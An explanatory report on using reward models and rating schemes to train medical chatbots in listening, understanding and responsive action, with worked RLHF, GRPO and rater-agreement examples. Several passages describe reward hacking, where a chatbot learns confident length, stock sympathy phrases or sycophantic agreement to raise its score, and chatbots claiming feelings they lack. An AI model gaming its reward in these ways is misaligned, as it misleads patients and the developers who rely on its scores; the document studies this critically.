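# Listening and Empathy as Training Objectives for Medical Chatbots

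## How a reward model trains a medical chatbot

A medical chatbot is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions about symptoms, diagnoses and treatment in ordinary language. Many of the people who use one for information are also frightened, or have only partly understood what a doctor told them. A good reply to such a person responds to what they wrote, interprets it correctly and offers something that fits their case. Nobody knows how to write those qualities into a language model as rules, so developers train for them instead. This requires a score for each reply, so that training can favour high-scoring replies over low-scoring ones.

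Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot being trained is called the policy, and the reward model scores its replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues the text it receives. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the policy writes new replies, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. OpenAI established this method with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how human comparisons between outputs supplied the reward signal.

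### A frightened message and two replies

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) includes a message from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, along with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. The writer, who is 28, has begun to deal with a blood pressure problem after neglecting it for years, and a cardiologist is checking for an undiagnosed aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the main artery that leaves the heart. The condition had sounded minor until the writer looked it up and read that people who go without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average.

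The writer asks whether coarctation seems unlikely, given regular check-ups until 18 and no high readings until about that age. The writer also asks whether there is reason for optimism at 28 if it does turn out to be coarctation, since the papers online are about infants who had surgery. The message mentions pale legs, cold feet, numbness in one leg when lying in certain positions, and a suspicion of being paranoid.

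The physician expresses sympathy and answers the first question with a maybe, since knowing would require an examination, a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, and an ultrasound scan of the heart. The physician then explains that the life-expectancy figure is a statistic about people who never get treated. The physician lists the complications that kill people with the disease and judges that the writer has most likely developed none of them. The physician calls the chances optimistic, promises that the writer will not suddenly drop dead, and advises against dwelling on the matter until the tests are done.

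ChatGPT's reply also opens with sympathy and describes the anxiety as understandable. It then defines coarctation, notes that cold feet and numb legs can have other causes, and recommends that a cardiologist evaluate the symptoms. It explains that surgery can repair or replace the narrowed section and that the outlook depends on severity, age and general health. It ends by encouraging trust in the healthcare team and suggesting a mental health professional for the anxiety. It does not mention the figure of 35.

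Only the physician's reply addresses what set off the panic. But it also shows a lapse in listening, because it lists high blood pressure first among the complications even though the writer's story starts with it. The chatbot's reply has a similar lapse, recommending a cardiologist to someone who already has one. Anyone scoring the two replies has to decide how much each of these things counts.

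### The training loop

Suppose a developer adds this message to a training set. The policy writes, say, four replies to it. The replies differ because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) by a weighted random draw. A scorer then assigns one number to each complete reply, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring replies more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with the next message.

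One popular rule for deciding which replies count as better is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. It compares each reply only with the others to the same message. For a reply with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ replies, the "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

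Suppose the four replies score 1, 7, 7 and 9 out of 10. Their mean is 6, so they differ from it by −5, +1, +1 and +3. The squares of those differences average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. This calculation divides by the number of replies, a form that *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on medical images, writes out in full. Dividing each difference by 3 gives advantages of −1.67, +0.33, +0.33 and +1. The update strongly discourages the reply that scored 1, fairly strongly encourages the one that scored 9, and slightly encourages the two that scored 7.

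Because a reply's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others, the least bad of the four replies gets a positive advantage even if they all ignore the patient's question about life expectancy. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that message. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to remedy this by making the sampled replies more varied.

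Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the top reply an advantage of 1.73, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10. Even if the extra tenth of a point came from noise or one more kind phrase, the update favors that reply as strongly as it would an excellent reply among useless ones. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division because the standard form gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

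The basic version of GRPO also gives every token of a reply the same advantage. If a reply opens with a stock sentence of sympathy, then correctly explains the figure of 35, and scores well, both the sentence and the explanation become more likely, even if only one of them raised the score. This misassigned credit may average out over many messages, because some replies will contain one without the other, but only if the scorer gives those replies different scores.

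Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage and penalise the policy for drifting too far from it. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text. Training can involve too many replies for a person to grade one by one, so the grading has to be automatic. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each.

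### Where the score comes from

The classic scorer is a reward model that developers fit to human preference pairs. People see two replies to the same message and choose one. The model gives each reply a number $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

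If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 2, the formula gives 0.73, which means we would expect people to choose A about 73 times out of 100. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because the gap is still 1. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

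The formula also gives the same result for disagreement as for indifference. If half the raters strongly prefer the physician's explanation to the coarctation patient and the other half strongly prefer the chatbot's gentler manner, the best-fitting gap is zero, just as it would be if no one had a preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens this kind of fitting to a hidden social welfare function, which determines whose preferences count without anyone having made that decision.

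A rater's choice between two replies also doesn't include the reason for it. Lambert illustrates the effect of RLHF with two answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one in effect tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that are most important to remember. Lambert presents the contrast as a matter of style, but the warmer answer also contains more specific advice. A rater who picks it may be rewarding the tone, the advice or both, and the reward model receives the same label in every case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

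A cheaper scorer is an LLM judge, a large language model that developers prompt or specially train to grade replies. The judge receives the patient's message, one or more replies, and instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the coarctation message might award points for explaining that the feared life-expectancy figure applies to untreated people, addressing surgery at 28, and acknowledging the fear. Someone has to think of the life-expectancy item before the judge can give credit for it, so developers often have another language model draft a separate rubric for each message. Developers must also decide how to combine the points into one reward.

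Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model graders is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while preference data from a model have little noise but a lot of bias. For empathy, the model's bias looks more dangerous. A tired rater may overvalue a sympathetic opening one day but not the next, so the errors partly cancel out. A judge model that overvalues such openings will tend to do so in every group of replies, steadily pushing the policy towards them. Lambert also cites work showing that language models favour their own responses over those of other models, which is a concern when the judge and the policy are closely related models.

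The remaining option is to measure an outcome. In mathematics, a short program can check whether the final answer is right. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medicine. Its chatbot questions a second language model, which plays a patient with a known illness, and then must give a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A model does the grading here too, but it compares the answer with the true diagnosis.

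A single training run can mix these scorers. Lai and colleagues also have an LLM judge score every turn of the conversation on eight qualities, from safety to humility. One is "empathy and clarity", which they define as the use of simple and reassuring language. This definition describes how a reply sounds, so a chatbot could satisfy it without taking in what the patient said. However, separate items in the same reward cover the quality of the chatbot's questions and whether it deals with the user's concerns.

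### Why every score is a proxy

Each of these numbers is a proxy for what the developer wants, meaning that it tracks the real goal in ordinary cases but can diverge from it in others. A preference model predicts what raters would choose, and a judge's grade reflects how one language model applied one set of instructions. Even the diagnosis check covers only the last line of a consultation.

The training algorithm reinforces any change in the text that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the reply. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lambert describes long, confident answers that score well without helping more, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, in its popular form the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

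The damage is hard to see during training because the score keeps rising. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This was a lenient test because both reward models came from the same kind of data and presumably shared many errors that comparing them could not reveal.

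The penalty for drifting from the original model slows this process but does not correct the score. If a reward model overvalues sympathetic phrases, a policy trained with a strong penalty will pick up somewhat fewer of them.

### Why empathy is harder to score than a diagnosis

The coarctation question has an answer, and the physician's reply names the scan that would confirm it. The scan would show whether a chatbot's diagnosis was right, wrong, or partly right (if it had listed coarctation second). Researchers who write a simulated case know the answer from the start. Graders with the same answer key should mostly agree.

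No test can fully determine which of two replies is more empathic. Lambert illustrates the general problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can prefer one poem to the other, but neither is correct in the way that an answer naming the president of the United States can be. Part of empathy can be checked, though. The patient mentioned a life expectancy of 35, and a rater can see whether a reply addresses it. The patient is the best judge of whether the physician's brisk reassurance would have been calming, but a single forum reply does not record the patient's reaction. Other judges may define empathy differently. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which laypeople tend to define clinical empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians give more weight to their own emotional experience.

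The same sentence can also deserve different scores in different conversations. "It is understandable that you are anxious" may suit a patient who is ashamed of worrying, but it delays the answer for someone who has asked whether they will die at 35. A reward model that receives only the reply cannot distinguish these cases, and one that receives the whole conversation still has to use that context when scoring.

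Which of the two replies scores higher depends on the scorer. Checking whether the diagnosis is correct could not separate them, because neither reply commits to one. A rubric with an item on the life-expectancy figure would favour the physician's reply, while a rubric that counted acknowledgements of feeling and advice to seek follow-up could easily favour the chatbot's. Either rubric could be labelled "empathy", but a policy would learn quite different habits from each.

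## What listening, understanding and responsive action mean

A developer who wants to reward empathy has to decide what the word covers. *Empathy is not so perfect!*, an essay on how to define the concept, finds no consensus about what empathy in a physician is. In the most common definition it reports, the physician understands the patient's perspective and emotions, communicates that understanding, and is motivated to help.

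### Clinical definitions

Mercer and Reynolds (2002), in *Empathy and quality of care*, define clinical empathy as the ability to understand the patient's situation, perspective and feelings, and what these mean to the patient; to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy; and to act on it with the patient in a helpful way. The checking is easy to overlook. A doctor who asks "so the fall is what worries you most?" gives the patient a chance to say no, while one who says "I understand how worried you are" gives the patient nothing to correct.

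Narrative medicine, which the physician and literary scholar Rita Charon developed, starts earlier, with how the clinician receives the story. Charon describes three movements: attention, in which the clinician takes in the patient's account; representation, in which the clinician puts it into words, often in writing; and affiliation, the alliance with the patient that forms through this work. Representation is the useful part for scoring a chatbot, because another reader can compare the written version with the original story.

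Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, treats clinical empathy as engaged curiosity about what an illness means to a particular person. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) defines it as emotion-guided imagining of what a moment, such as receiving a cancer diagnosis, feels like or means to the patient. The clinician imagines being the patient in that predicament, rather than asking "how would I feel?" This curiosity also helps with diagnosis, because a clinician who doesn't ask whether exhaustion or depression came first may treat the wrong problem. One patient may become exhausted, stop working and then get depressed, while another feels exhausted every morning when thinking about a life that was already depressing.

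### What a scorer can look for

A reward model sees only text, so each of these abilities needs a counterpart that is visible in a conversation.

Listening means attending to what the patient says and drawing out what they have not yet said. A chatbot shows it by asking questions and using the answers. *Role of a Semiotics-Based Curriculum in Empathy Enhancement*, a study of medical students, describes a teaching model with three skills: recognising, exploring and acknowledging a patient's needs. A reply can sound attentive without exploring those needs. Ruben and colleagues give a sentence beginning "You mentioned that…" as an example of active listening, but a language model can repeat a detail without using it.

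Understanding means correctly grasping what happened, what it means to the patient, and what the patient fears or wants. A chatbot's understanding, unlike its tone, can be incorrect. It may identify the symptoms but misjudge what the patient fears, or recognize the fear but miss what the patient is asking.

Responsive action is advice, information or a next step that fits what this patient disclosed. One way to judge the fit is to ask whether the advice would need to change if the patient had disclosed something else. "See a cardiologist" is good advice for many people with a suspected heart problem, but it doesn't fit the coarctation patient, who already had a cardiologist.

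A reply can show affective empathy, sympathy or warmth without listening, understanding or responsive action. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, as when a reader also feels dread at the life-expectancy figure of 35. Sympathy is feeling sorry for someone. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a paper on a questionnaire for medical students, distinguishes sympathy from empathy in patient care, which it defines as mainly understanding, together with a capacity to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. Warmth is only a friendly, caring tone.

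Mistaking reassurance or agreement for empathy is riskier because both involve claims that can be wrong. Telling the coarctation patient that sudden death is unlikely is a medical judgement that could be false for another patient. Agreement endorses a patient's belief, which isn't necessary for understanding what they believe and why.

Responsive action does not fit easily within the definition of empathy. *Teaching empathy and compassion to healthcare providers in palliative care*, a review, describes empathy as feeling, understanding and communicating, and reserves "compassion" for the further step of wanting to reduce the suffering and then acting. Judith Hall, a psychologist who worked with Ruben on the forum study, considers "empathy" too vague and recommends naming the specific behaviours, skills or feelings instead, which seems right for a reward as well.

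### Patients and physicians define it differently

The scorer has to choose whose definition of empathy to use. Bennett-Weston and Howick report in *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* that most definitions of therapeutic empathy rest on practitioners' views and few take account of patients'.

In *What is clinical empathy?* (2021), 89 cancer patients, 95 physicians, 152 members of the public and 150 students rated how well each of 49 things a physician might do fitted their own idea of empathy. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named "conscientious and reassuring", "relationship oriented" and "emotionally involved". The first group includes doing the job carefully, which is surprising if one thinks of empathy as a feeling. The emotional side mattered relatively more to physicians than to laypeople, as in the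 research that Ruben and colleagues cite. Cancer patients surveyed for *What is Empathy?* valued being able to reach the clinician as well as a caring manner.

The division may not hold everywhere. *Defining clinical empathy* (2021), which ran focus groups with 69 people in Singapore, found that doctors, nurses, students and allied health workers had a consistent idea of empathy. But the fact that professionals agree on what empathy is doesn't mean that they know how they come across. Another study reports its result in its title, *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*.

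A developer therefore probably needs different judges for different qualities. The patient is the authority on whether a reply identified the fear, while a clinician can better judge whether the advice is safe and fits the case. Any careful reader can check whether the reply gets the facts of the message right. How much these judges agree on rating scales is a separate problem.

### How the three come apart

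Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she keeps skipping her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot asks what makes them hard to take. She says that she gets dizzy when she stands up, and that last week she fell in the kitchen and lay there frightened for some time. The chatbot could reply in at least three ways.

In one case, the chatbot asks an excellent open question, then recommends a pill box and a phone alarm without using the answer. A scorer that counted open questions would give it full marks. The definition of listening therefore has to include what happens after the question.

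In another, the chatbot correctly says that she has been skipping the tablets because standing up makes her dizzy, and that the fall frightened her. It then advises her to take medicines as prescribed, eat less salt and exercise. The chatbot shows understanding, but its advice could be dangerous because it tells her to resume the tablets that may have made her fall.

In the last reply, the chatbot tells her to ring the prescriber today, report the fall, and ask whether the dose or the drug should change. It doesn't mention her fright. This reply does her the most good, and its advice makes sense only if the chatbot took in what she said. But a sentence restating her account would have been kind, and it would also have given her the chance to correct the chatbot if she meant that the room spins rather than that she feels faint.

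### Hard cases

Some patients want only a fact. Someone who asks how long to fast before a cholesterol test should get a number of hours, and a paragraph about how stressful tests can be would show poor listening. But a patient may also ask a plain question to see how the listener responds before raising a worry. Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients at first gave only emotional hints, such as an anxious remark that a headache "just kept coming back", and revealed more when they sensed that the physician had recognized the importance of the hint. Those patients were talking to human physicians, and typed text carries fewer such hints. A sensible rule is to answer the question first and explore further only if something in the message suggests a worry. Rewarding the chatbot for exploring in every conversation would teach it to ask intrusive questions.

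Other patients believe something false. A man might refuse insulin because his aunt lost a foot a year after she started it. Understanding him means recognizing that he saw an amputation follow insulin and naturally concluded that insulin caused it. A responsive reply explains that years of high blood sugar can damage feet, and that doctors often start insulin when the disease is already advanced. A reply that simply respects his decision would be sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, even though it may feel more supportive to him. The chatbot can describe the belief as his without agreeing with it.

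In an emergency, action has to come first. If a man reports crushing chest pain and adds that he doesn't want to bother anyone at this hour, the reply should open by telling him to call an ambulance. Listening still matters, because his reluctance is most likely to stop him calling. The reply can address that reluctance in half a sentence by saying that ambulance crews want calls like this one, whereas a long acknowledgement of his fear would delay the call.

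The definitions hold in these cases, but no fixed ordering or weighting of the three qualities does. The coarctation message is easier, since the writer states both the fear and the questions. The physician's explanation of the figure of 35 counts as both understanding and responsive action, although the advice not to think about it too much is of little use to someone in a panic. The chatbot's reply offers little of either quality. Neither reply includes a question for the writer. Ruben and colleagues excluded the 12 of the original 195 replies that requested more information, because such requests imply that the conversation continued. Half of listening is drawing people out, and their comparison therefore provides little evidence about it.

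### Can a system without feelings be empathic?

None of the three qualities, as defined here, requires the chatbot to feel anything. Montemayor and colleagues would say that they therefore miss empathy itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy is emotion-guided imagining of one patient's experience. The clinician's emotional resonance with the patient directs attention to what matters in the story.
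2. Its medical benefits depend on patients sensing that attention in real time. When they do, they disclose more, follow treatment more often and cope better with bad news.
3. An AI system has neither the resonance nor a motive to help. It can only represent patients in general and apply rules to the data about this one.
4. A system might imitate the behaviour, which the paper calls "empathy*". Without a motive to help, though, it would attend to the right thing only by accident.
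5. Imitation is also unethical. It deceives patients who take it for the real thing, and even when patients know better, calling it empathy lowers what people expect of human care.

They conclude that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, which means recognizing what someone feels, but they find this ominous because psychopathic patients are good at it too.

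The argument depends less on inner feeling than it first appears to. In answering objections, Montemayor and colleagues say that the person giving empathy needs no particular felt experience, but that the clinical benefits require the recipient to feel empathised with. This weakens the case for impossibility, because what a patient senses depends at least partly on what the other party says and does. The argument then rests mostly on motive and on the claim about accident.

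That claim seems too strong. If training has repeatedly rewarded a chatbot for picking out the detail that frightens a patient, its success on the next message is not luck in any ordinary sense. But developers should take a weaker version of the objection seriously. The chatbot will be reliable only as far as the training score was right, and if it has no concern for the patient beyond what training gave it, it has nothing to fall back on where the score was wrong.

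Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues from the recipient's side. People respond well to AI empathy until they learn that it came from a machine, and Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote two explanations from Perry. One is that knowing a machine wrote the words destroys any sense that someone is sharing the pain or joy. The other is that human empathy takes time and emotional effort, so giving it shows the recipient that they matter, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing to offer it.

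Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child recognises it, and that attitudes to machines can change. They cite an experiment in which people rated an AI system as more empathetic after researchers led them to believe it had caring motives. This shows that perceptions can change, but not that the new perception is more accurate, and a company could use the same technique to mislead people. On the effort empathy takes, they point to a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and suggest that the recipients would not have valued it less for that reason. That suggestion is a guess about the recipients, and the empathy in the study still came from humans.

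Developers can take the simpler approach of rewarding the communication and making no claim about what lies behind it. *In praise of empathic AI* takes this approach, referring only to "expressions of empathy". *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a planned review, goes further and argues that requiring a chatbot to feel sets a higher standard than health care normally uses, since health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly meet that definition.

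I think the developers' answer is enough to justify training, but it leaves a good deal open.

The protocol's definition leaves out the intention to help, which the Jefferson paper includes and which nobody has shown a chatbot to have. The answer also doesn't establish whether patients who know they are talking to a machine would get the benefits that Montemayor and colleagues list. The researchers expect that they would not, but say the question needs empirical research.

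The setting probably matters. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes between uses where a person needs only assistance and psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where many consider it essential that the patient feels truly cared for. A chatbot could explain a scan result well without making the patient feel that way.

Perry told the magazine Nautilus that a chatbot claiming to feel someone's pain is "just faking it", and *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls such a response untruthful. A reward can address this dishonesty fairly easily by penalising claims to share a feeling while still crediting an accurate description of the patient's situation. A reward can do less about responsibility. *Why care resists coding* objects that a medical AI system is not answerable to the patient as a clinician is, and changing the system's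 wording will not make it so.

### Writing the understanding down

Even if a chatbot lacks a human listener's inner states, developers can make it write out what it has taken from a patient's message before it replies. *RECAP* (Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sequence of prompts and no further training. The name stands for Reflect, Extract, Calibrate, Align and Produce.

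Their worked example is a patient who began chemotherapy after a cancer diagnosis a month earlier. The treatment is making the patient very sick, and the patient is scared that this won't improve. The patient's sons keep asking if everything is okay, and the patient doesn't know what to tell them. The model works through five steps:

1. It summarises the situation in neutral terms: a serious illness, difficult treatment, and a patient who feels overwhelmed and anxious about the future.
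2. It names three psychological factors and gives each a value. Control is low, support is moderate and uncertainty about the outcome is high.
3. It lists emotions the patient may have, here anxiety, fear, overwhelm, sadness, hope, guilt and helplessness.
4. It rates how likely they are. Anxiety, fear and overwhelm get 5, guilt 4, sadness 3 and hope 2.
5. It writes a reply that acknowledges the likeliest feelings first and then offers guidance.

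A clinician can inspect or override the intermediate steps, which is useful in this example because the summary leaves out the sons. They are reflected only in the "moderate" support, and perhaps in the guilt, although what to tell them is the closest thing to a question in the message. The paper prints the opening of the reply, which doesn't mention them either, so a reader without the summary could not tell whether the model had missed the sons or would address them later. The summary makes the omission plain, and someone could correct it before the patient saw anything.

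The written steps are a partial record of understanding, since they cover the patient's feelings much more than what the patient wants to know. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a mistake in the summary can lead to a confident but distorted emotional profile. They consider the method unsuitable for triage, urgent symptoms and risk of self-harm, where attention to emotion can weaken the sense of urgency. They also note that it may respond too gently to patients who play down their distress.

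Two oncology research fellows rated replies to 25 invented but realistic scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. RECAP averaged 3.41 out of 5, against 2.93 to 2.95 for three simpler prompts, one of which told the model to act as a supportive clinician. The gains were largest for supportiveness and recognising emotion, and smaller for completeness. In three-turn conversations the advantage nearly vanished, with RECAP scoring 3.77 and a plain prompt 3.71. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, communication scores rose while accuracy fell slightly.

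These ratings cover the final replies, so they don't show that the intermediate steps were correct. A separate, non-medical test compared the human consensus on how strongly people would feel various emotions with the models' estimates. With RECAP, the smallest model's average distance from that consensus fell from 5.1 to 4.1. The largest model's distance went from 2.2 to 2.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

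A developer could apply this idea in training by grading the chatbot's written understanding as well as its reply. The grader would need something to compare that understanding with, which the longer scenarios in the RECAP study provide. In one, a language model plays a 20-year-old student with Hodgkin lymphoma who begins by ruling out a semester off because their parents have worked too hard. The student's hidden goal is to find ways to study despite the cognitive effects of chemotherapy. A grader given that goal can check whether the chatbot discovered it and whether its advice then changed.

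## Rating and coding schemes, and how far raters agree

Researchers have been grading the way clinicians talk to patients since at least the 1970s, so a developer who needs reward criteria can borrow some from existing rating instruments. These instruments differ in who does the rating and what the rater looks at, which largely determines whether they measure listening, understanding or responsive action. Two people using the same instrument often give different scores for some of the qualities that a developer most wants to reward.

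### Questionnaires for patients

Stewart Mercer and Reynolds wrote the definition of clinical empathy that includes checking and acting on one's understanding. In 2004, Mercer also helped develop the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure, which patients fill in themselves. In *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015), patients completed it immediately after seeing a nurse.

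Patients rate the clinician on ten items from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* paraphrases all ten. Two are about listening (letting patients tell their story and the level of listening), and one is about fully understanding the patient's concerns. Explaining things, helping the patient take control and involving the patient in treatment decisions come close to responsive action. The rest, such as putting the patient at ease and having a positive outlook, are closer to warmth.

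It is less clear whether patients tell these qualities apart. *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that a single factor accounts for 74.82% of the variance in answers to the Italian version. A factor is an underlying quantity that statisticians infer from items that rise and fall together, so patients who gave a high mark on one item tended to give high marks on the others. But in *Reliability and validity of the Croatian version of Consultation and Relational Empathy*, a study of 568 patients, Hanževački, Jakovina and colleagues (2015) found two components that explained only 43.6% of the variance and didn't match the structure the questionnaire's developers intended. A high mark for understanding may therefore mostly mean that the patient liked the visit.

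Patients also can't easily mark a clinician down for failing to ask a question they didn't know was important. The woman who fell in her kitchen might give a chatbot full marks for listening even if it never asked whether she had hit her head. The total score covers the whole consultation, so it gives a training algorithm no information about which reply earned it.

### Coding what the patient says and how the clinician responds

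Coders who use the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences (VR-CoDES) start from the patient's words. As *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* explains, a "concern" is a clear statement of an unpleasant emotion, such as a woman saying that she lay frightened on the floor. A "cue" only hints at such an emotion, as when a patient says that a headache "just kept coming back."

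Coders also note whether the patient volunteered the cue or concern or the clinician drew it out. *Affective communication with patients with limited health literacy in the palliative phase* treats those the clinician drew out as an indicator of how much space the clinician gives the patient, which is close to a direct measure of listening. Finally, coders put the clinician's response into one of 17 categories, based on whether it gives the patient room to say more and how explicitly it refers to what the patient said. *Communication quality between parents and siblings of children with chronic disorders* describes an adaptation that regroups the responses that give room into listening, validating and exploring.

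Giving information or advice is coded as a response that *reduces* space, which is a problem for a medical chatbot. The physician who explained the life-expectancy figure of 35 to the coarctation patient would probably get that code. The code is a reasonable description, because an explanation moves the conversation away from the feeling. But a developer who turned the codes into points would penalise the part of the reply that helped most.

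The Empathic Communication Coding System (ECCS) is simpler. Coders look for "empathic opportunities", in which a patient mentions an emotion, some progress or a challenge, and give the clinician's response a level:

- 0: denial of the patient's perspective
- 1: perfunctory recognition
- 2: implicit recognition
- 3: acknowledgement
- 4: confirmation
- 5: a statement of shared feeling or experience

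A reward based on this ladder should stop at level 4, since a chatbot cannot honestly claim a shared feeling or experience. The levels also don't depend on what the clinician does next. "That fall must have frightened you" gets the same level whether the clinician then advises the patient to ring the prescriber or to keep taking the tablets.

Rey Velasco, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-narrative review of coding tools for healthcare interactions*, compared 11 such schemes. They report coder agreement of 0.73 for the clinician's responses in the ECCS and 0.93 in VR-CoDES, with 0.70 for spotting the patient's cues and concerns. The review describes this measure as the share of codes on which coders agreed, which does not correct for chance agreement. The reviewers also knew of no validated method for analysing health conversations conducted through written messages over a longer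 period, as on a forum. Most of these schemes were developed on speech, where a pause or a tone of voice can be a cue.

### Questions, reflections and set phrases

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Coders who use the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) count how often the counsellor asks questions, gives advice, confronts the client, or "reflects", which means saying back what the client has said or implied. Questions are evidence of listening, and reflections are evidence of understanding. But Rey Velasco and colleagues point out that coders count these behaviours without following how one leads to the next, so an excellent question earns credit even if it leads only to a suggestion to use a pill box.

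EPITOME adapts some of these ideas to written peer support, mostly about mental health. Raters score a reply as 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three scales:

- *Emotional Reactions*: the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern.
- *Interpretations*: the reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences.
- *Explorations*: the reply tries to find out more about them.

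There is no scale for advice or any other action. The wording of Interpretations is also a little loose, because a reply can communicate an understanding that is wrong. If a reply confidently but wrongly told the insulin patient that he was scared of needles, a rater who didn't check his message might well give it a 2.

Clinicians who have to break bad news often learn NURSE (Naming, Understanding, Respecting, Supporting and Exploring). It is a guide to responding to emotion, not a scale, but a language model can grade against it. Sehgal, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, built a chatbot that plays a seriously ill patient, then quotes the places where the clinician missed a chance for empathy and suggests better wording. One suggestion, "I know this must be difficult to hear," suits nearly any bad news, so a policy could learn to use it everywhere. Some of the 17 clinicians and students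 who tried the system found the framework too rigid for real conversations.

### The scales used for Google's AMIE

AMIE is a conversational system from Google that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) tested it in the format of a clinical skills exam, with actors playing patients over text chat. The researchers adapted their rating items from a review of best practice in patient-centred communication (PCCBP), a UK Royal College of Physicians practical exam (PACES), and the UK General Medical Council's patient questionnaire (GMCPQ).

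On the AMIE scales, the actors rated things like politeness and being listened to, while specialist physicians rated history-taking, communication and the treatment plan. The specialists had the case file, including the correct diagnosis and the parts of the history that a very good consultation would have uncovered, so these are the only scales here with a built-in way to check whether the advice fits the case. But they are expensive, and only one specialist rated each consultation.

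The patients' items have a different weakness, which is that scores can all fall near the top of the scale and leave a developer little to train on. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the actors playing patients gave average scores for "Listening to you" of 0.87 to AMIE on video, 0.87 to the physicians and 0.83 to AMIE in text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, gave each case ten "red flags", symptoms that examiners thought it important to cover. The chatbot, AMIE, covered 64.2% of them, against 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of human clinicians. Red flags capture only the medical side of listening, but they are useful to developers because they show exactly which questions the chatbot failed to ask.

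| Instrument | Listening | Understanding | Responsive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Story told, patient listened to | Concerns fully understood | Explanation, shared decisions |
| VR-CoDES | Cues drawn out, room to say more | Acknowledgement of content or feeling | Coded as reducing space |
| ECCS | Response to each opportunity | Confirmation of the patient's perspective | None |
| MISC | Questions | Reflections | Advice, counted whether or not it fits |
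| EPITOME | Explorations | Interpretations | None |
| NURSE | Exploring | Naming, Understanding | Supporting, loosely |
| AMIE scales | History-taking, "Listening to you" | Understanding of concerns | Treatment plan, checked against the case |

### Weighted kappa

Raters who agree 80% of the time may still be doing little better than chance, especially if they give most replies the same score. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The weighted version also treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one, which makes sense when the scores are steps on a scale. With the usual squared weights, it is

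$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores. $D_e$ is the average squared difference we would expect if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

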